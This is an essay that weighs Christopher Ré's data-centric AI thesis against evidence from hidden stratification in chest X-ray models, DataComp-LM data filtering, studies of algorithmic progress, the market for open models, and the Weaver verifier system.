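*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), by Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues including Ré and Dunnmon, makes a better case for examining data closely. It studied a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. The network seemed to work, detecting collapsed lungs with an AUC of 87%, in line with published results.

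A radiologist then reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. The AUC was 94% on patients with a drain and 77% on those without one. The network had probably learned to look for the tube. Since 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had drains, the problem didn't show in the average. The network did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis, because an untreated collapsed lung can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless.

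Patients without drains are a hidden subclass, a group that nobody has labelled separately within a larger class. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found others. A network for detecting hip fractures caught 98% of fractures overall but only 90% of subtle ones. On a set of bone X-rays, a network did poorly on worn joints, which the original labellers had marked "abnormal" only 60% of the time.

This is strong evidence for part of Ré's argument. A team that only compared average scores could try many architectures without noticing the drains, and someone had to look at the images to find the problem. But this doesn't show that data work alone will fix it. GEORGE, a method that Ré and colleagues developed later, searches for such groups automatically by clustering the network's internal features within each class. That search is data-centric, but GEORGE then retrains the network with a different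 training algorithm to do better on the group with the highest error.

Clustering doesn't always find the right groups. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple version on the X-rays of collapsed lungs, 84% of the images in the low-error cluster showed drains, compared with 17% in the high-error cluster. But on the bone X-rays, it barely separated the groups.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages networks to ignore irrelevant variation. If a network's features no longer record which scanner took an image, clustering those features won't reveal that the network fails on one scanner. Hospital records may not help either. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically important failures don't always match the information developers have, and that methods for protecting groups on which a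 model performs poorly usually assume someone can already identify those groups.

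## Whether the argument holds for foundation models

A foundation model, such as GPT-3, is a large model trained on broad data and used for many tasks. A shop that wants to find complaints among its messages can now describe the task in a sentence instead of labelling 10,000 messages. Ré had argued that such labelling gave a company its advantage, so he needed a new version of his argument. He and Arora published one in October 2022, *Foundation Models are Entering their Data-Centric Era*, and warned that much of it was conjecture.

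Ré and Arora describe the field's history as a pendulum. Engineers once chose by hand which features of the data a model would use, and deep learning took over the job because people "were pretty bad" at it. Free software then made deep learning available to everyone, and training data became what set one system apart from another. Ré and Arora expected the same to happen with foundation models. Their main evidence was how quickly open models such as OPT, Meta's counterpart to GPT-3, had appeared.

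The post contains two predictions, and one could come true without the other. The first is that models will become commodities while data distinguishes one system from another. The second is that "smarter dataset collection methods lead to smaller and better models". A well-chosen set of web pages might improve every model trained on it without giving any developer an advantage, because its makers can put it online for free.

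### What a token count leaves out

Researchers usually measure a training set in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, which Ré and Arora praise, found that a model should be trained on about 20 tokens per parameter (another name for a weight). Ré and Arora call the token count "a bit of a crude proxy for the information content of data". A page of spam counts as much as a page of a physics textbook, and an article that 50 websites have copied counts 50 times.

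They suspect that something like entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, would work better. Unpredictability can't be the whole answer, though, because random digits are completely unpredictable and a model learns nothing useful from them.

### Ask Me Anything

The post also describes a method from Ré's group for getting better results from small models. *Ask Me Anything* (Arora, Narayan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that reads "John invited Mark to watch Jurassic Park with his family at the theater" and has to decide whether John went to the park. The usual prompt tells the model to output "True or False". The group's method instead has the model turn the claim into a question, such as "Where did John go?", and then answer it. The method repeats this with several differently worded prompts, treats the answers as votes, and weighs them much as Snorkel's label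 model does.

On three tasks, switching to open questions raised the average score of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, from 41.7% to 71.5%, probably because open questions were much more common in its training data. In a sample of that data, they were about 1,000 times as common as instructions to choose between fixed answers. With the full method, GPT-J matched or beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 15 of 20 benchmarks. It gained less on questions that require recalling a fact with no text to consult, so Ré and Arora concluded that the main value of a larger model was the facts it had memorised.

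This was an impressive result in 2022, but the comparison was uneven. GPT-3's scores came from its original 2020 paper, which used ordinary prompts, while the small model, GPT-J, used the new method. GPT-J therefore caught up partly because GPT-3 was poorly prompted. The method also leaves the training data unchanged and runs the model several times per question. Ré and Arora count it as data-centric because it shapes the model's input, which is a very broad use of the term.

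### Changing only the data

A proper test of the second prediction must vary only the data. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) set up such a test as a competition in *DataComp-LM*. Entrants choose training data from 240 trillion tokens of web text, train a standard model on it with standard code, and evaluate the model on 53 tasks. Mayee Chen, one of the paper's dozens of authors, had also worked on *Ask Me Anything*.

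The table shows how some ways of choosing text performed with a 1.4-billion-parameter model. The score is an average over 22 tasks, scaled so that random guessing gets 0 and perfect answers get 100.

| Filter | What it does | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic clean-up only | Removes spam and duplicates | 27.5 |
| PageRank | Keeps pages that others are likely to link to | 26.1 |
| SemDedup | Drops documents that repeat others' meaning | 27.1 |
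| AskLLM | Keeps documents a language model finds helpful | 28.6 |
| Perplexity | Keeps text a small language model finds predictable | 29.0 |
| fastText | Keeps text that resembles chosen examples | 30.2 |

Ré and Arora were right that tokens aren't equally useful, but these results don't favour entropy as the measure of usefulness. Keeping the more predictable text helped, but dropping documents with similar content didn't. A simple classifier based on words and word pairs worked best. Li and colleagues trained it to distinguish random web pages from two kinds of good example: instructions with answers, and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms.

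Li and colleagues then compared their filtered dataset with FineWeb-Edu, another filtered collection, by training a 7-billion-parameter model on each. After 280 billion tokens, the model trained on their data scored 50.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets 25%, and the FineWeb-Edu model scored 37.3%. The model trained on their data had already reached 38.3% after half as many tokens, so switching to the better text helped more than doubling the training on FineWeb-Edu. Leaked test questions don't seem to explain the result, because the score didn't fall when they removed the overlaps with the test that they could find.

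A longer run reached 64% on MMLU, close to the 66% of Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 6.6 times less computation. This comparison is less controlled because the two training recipes differ. The models are also similar in size, at 7 and 8 billion parameters, so the saving is in training computation. "Better" has held up well, but "smaller" has held up only in the sense that a small model can now do what once took a larger one.

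It is still unclear how far this scales, because Li and colleagues trained nothing above 7 billion parameters. Rankings of datasets on their smaller models did predict the rankings at 7 billion well, which is encouraging. But strict filtering leaves less text to train on. Their final dataset has 3.8 trillion tokens, and Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion, so a run of that length would need about four passes through the filtered data.

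In his 2026 conference talk *Data Quality is the Compute Multiplier*, Ari Morcos, who runs the data-curation company DatologyAI, said that careful selection typically leaves too little text. His company gets around this by having language models rewrite the best documents in other forms, such as a list of true-or-false questions about a corporate takeover. He also reported that curating the data for a model that handles images and text raised its score by about 14 points with everything else held constant. Li and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment, but Morcos sells data curation, and he added that companies have a strong incentive not to publish how they curate. The rewriting also makes it harder to divide credit between data and models, because a model now writes part of the data.

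### Architecture and scale

Studies of the longer history of language models attribute much less of their progress to data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) starts from an earlier estimate that better methods made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. By the same estimate, developers used about ten million times more computation, so the added computation contributed more than all the better methods combined.

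Gundlach and colleagues measure each improvement by how much computation it saves. If a new method needs one unit of computation to match the old one's result with ten, the gain is 10. They trained small models, changed one part at a time, and found that most changes gave a gain of less than 2. The exception was the switch from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, to the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. That gain was 7.9 at an easy target and 29 at a harder one, and it kept growing with scale.

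Extrapolating to the models of 2023, they can account for a total gain of 3,360. The switch to an early form of Transformer contributes 352, and Chinchilla's better balance between parameters and tokens contributes 3.7. Gains multiply, so the fair way to divide the credit is by logarithms:

log(352 × 3.7) / log(3,360) ≈ 0.88

Two changes therefore explain 88% of the total. Neither involved choosing better text, although the second did involve using more of it.

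This is a serious problem for any claim that data has driven AI progress in general, but less of a problem for the prediction Ré and Arora made. Gundlach and colleagues left data selection out of the total because the published estimates, which put the gain at up to threefold, were too uncertain. Including the full threefold gain would give data about 12% of the credit. That share is modest, but it is larger than the share for most later refinements to the Transformer, which are the right comparison for a forecast about what happens once architectures settle down. The experiments varied the method but not the data, so they could not have shown a large effect of data.

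The extrapolation is also long, since the largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has favoured large-scale training but suggests another explanation, that developers may have come up with methods that suit large scale because they were scaling up anyway. In that case, the past split reflects where developers looked more than where gains were available.

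### Are the models commodities?

Ré repeated the commodity forecast several times in 2023. In *AI's Linux Moment*, Ré (2023) compared open models to Linux and called changing the data "arguably the most reliable way" to improve a model. He expected many models rather than a few giant ones, partly because companies hold far more data than the public web does and are unlikely to contribute it to a shared model. An April post on Hazy Research's site is titled "In The ChatGPT Era, Your Data is More Valuable Than Ever".

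In *Is AI Rare or Everywhere?*, published in March, Ré (2023) pointed out how quickly slower groups had caught up with the leaders. From this he tentatively concluded that AI may be "dangerous like gunpowder and not like nuclear weapons", though he called the conclusion crude. Governments control nuclear weapons by restricting ingredients such as plutonium, but that may not work for something people can make all over the world.

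Capable open-weight models are now plentiful. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, 16 times as many as GPT-3. Open models stayed close to the best closed ones for most of 2025, but the closed ones then pulled ahead again. In late 2026 the strongest models on the market come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which keep the weights private, and the leading labs have stronger models that they haven't released. Open models can also be hard to use, since Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes of memory even at four bits per parameter.

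This hardly weakens Ré's argument for an ordinary company, because renting a closed model gives it no edge over a competitor who can rent the same one. For the labs, the forecast has failed so far, because a model that nobody else can train or download is an advantage. Ré partly anticipated this in a May post for Hazy Research (2023), where he wrote that the technical barrier was "rapidly commoditizing" but that the business and resource barriers "aren't going anywhere". Computing power is one such resource, and a shortage could make even rented models scarce. Morcos said that Google had capped Meta's use of its Gemini models because it lacked capacity, and that OpenAI had effectively begun selling guaranteed capacity in advance.

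The behaviour of companies that publish their models suggests that data has stayed scarce. As Stanford HAI points out, a company can release a model's weights, keep back the training data and code, and still call the result open. Ré would predict that pattern, though fear of copyright claims could also produce it. But Li and colleagues put their filtered dataset online for anyone to train on, which shows that curated public text can become a commodity just as a model can.

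Private data is more likely to provide a lasting advantage. Morcos described a project with the information company Thomson Reuters that further trained an open model on 100 billion tokens of the company's legal material and public text. The model's score on a legal benchmark rose by about five points, and later fine-tuning helped almost three times as much as it had without this step. He gave no result for a model further trained on only the public text, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from material that competitors couldn't obtain.

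### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that AI systems with human knowledge built in repeatedly lose to general methods that use more computation. Chess and Go programs with human strategy built in, for instance, lost to programs that relied on search and learning. If Sutton is right, experts who write labelling functions may be repeating that mistake.

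Ré answers that he puts the knowledge in the data and leaves the model general. He and Arora readily accept that it was right to replace hand-made features with deep learning. This rebuts Sutton's argument as stated, which was mostly about how people design systems, but only partly rebuts his broader point. Choosing data by hand is also a way to build human knowledge into a machine, and automation may outperform it too.

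The experiments by Li and colleagues support both sides. They found that human judgements of quality were of limited use in picking training text, and that an automatic filter did better. Adding Wikipedia, books and other sources that people consider high-quality helped weaker datasets but made their best one slightly worse. Yet people chose the filter's good examples, and using instructions and simple explanations instead of conventional choices such as Wikipedia and books improved the result by 3.5 points. A few human decisions, applied by a program to billions of pages, therefore made a large difference. This is close to how Snorkel works, and Sutton's lesson doesn't rule out the approach.

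More computation does not explain all of the improvement in language models. According to *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, the computation needed for a given level of language performance has halved roughly every eight months. Better data may be one reason.

### The group's own work

Ré's research group has not followed his advice very closely. Its website lists 26 blog posts from January 2023 to August 2026. At least 15 are about architectures or fast code for GPUs, the chips used to train and run most AI models. Only two have "data" in the title, and the more recent is from April 2023. Blog titles are a rough guide to a group's research, but people who think models are commodities would be unlikely to spend so much time on them.

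Ré explained the shift in *How Foundation Models Changed our Work* in November 2022. Speed had become a key problem, and his group's FlashAttention, which borrows ideas from databases, made Transformers run much faster. The group also wanted models that could read longer inputs. Doubling the input length roughly quadruples the computation for a standard Transformer, but only doubles it for S4, an architecture the group developed. Longer inputs leave room for more instructions and examples, so this work partly serves the data-centric aim of telling a model more about the task. The post also lists continuing work on data, including Domino, a tool that looks for groups of examples that a model handles badly.

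Ré added another reason in March 2023. If many architectures can produce the same abilities, researchers are free to look for one that uses less energy or runs faster. His group had just helped show that Hyena, an architecture without the Transformer's attention mechanism, could succeed on language. This fits the commodity argument well, since producers try to make commodities more cheaply.

It fits less well with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that LSTMs fell further behind Transformers as computation grew. Some architectures are clearly not interchangeable. Ré also asked in the same post whether a new architecture could learn from far less data. If one could, some of the improvement he had expected from better data would come from a better model.

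### Weak verifiers

In 2025 the group applied Snorkel's central idea to checking language models' answers. If a model attempts a maths problem many times, at least one attempt may be right, but the correct one still has to be identified. Perfect checkers exist for some tasks, such as formal proofs. For other tasks, *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, including Ré, 2025) combines up to 33 imperfect checkers, all of them language models that judge or score answers. Their success rates differ by up to 37.5 percentage points.

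Their system, Weaver, turns each checker's output into a yes or no, discards the unreliable checkers, and estimates the accuracy of the others from how often they agree. The estimate also requires the share of answers that are right, because this affects how often checkers approve the same answer. Suppose two checkers each approve 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and make their mistakes independently. If 60% of the answers are right, both checkers approve 0.6 × 0.9² + 0.4 × 0.2², or about 50% of them. If only 30% are right, both approve about 27%. Weaver estimates the share of right answers from a labelled set of 1% of the test questions, which can be as few as five to ten questions.

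With answers from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, Weaver averaged 87.7% across several maths and reasoning tasks, compared with 86.7% for OpenAI's o3-mini, which had much more training in reasoning. Weaver also beat a majority vote among the answers by 13.5% and an unweighted average of the checkers' scores by 17.1%. Weighting mattered far more here than in Zhang and colleagues' tests of Snorkel-style labelling, where a majority vote did slightly better than the label model. One plausible reason is that Snorkel's users can rewrite a bad labelling function, while Weaver has to use the checkers as they are.

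Running dozens of checkers on every answer takes a lot of computation, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter model to imitate the combined score, much as Snorkel's last step trains a model on combined labels. The model kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation for checking by up to 99.97%.

Weaver is good evidence that Snorkel's statistics are still useful, but weak evidence that data matters more than models, because the votes come from models and most of the gain comes from running them many times. Similar checkers can also produce errors in Weaver, just as copied labelling functions do in Snorkel, and language models may make the same mistakes because they learn from much the same text.
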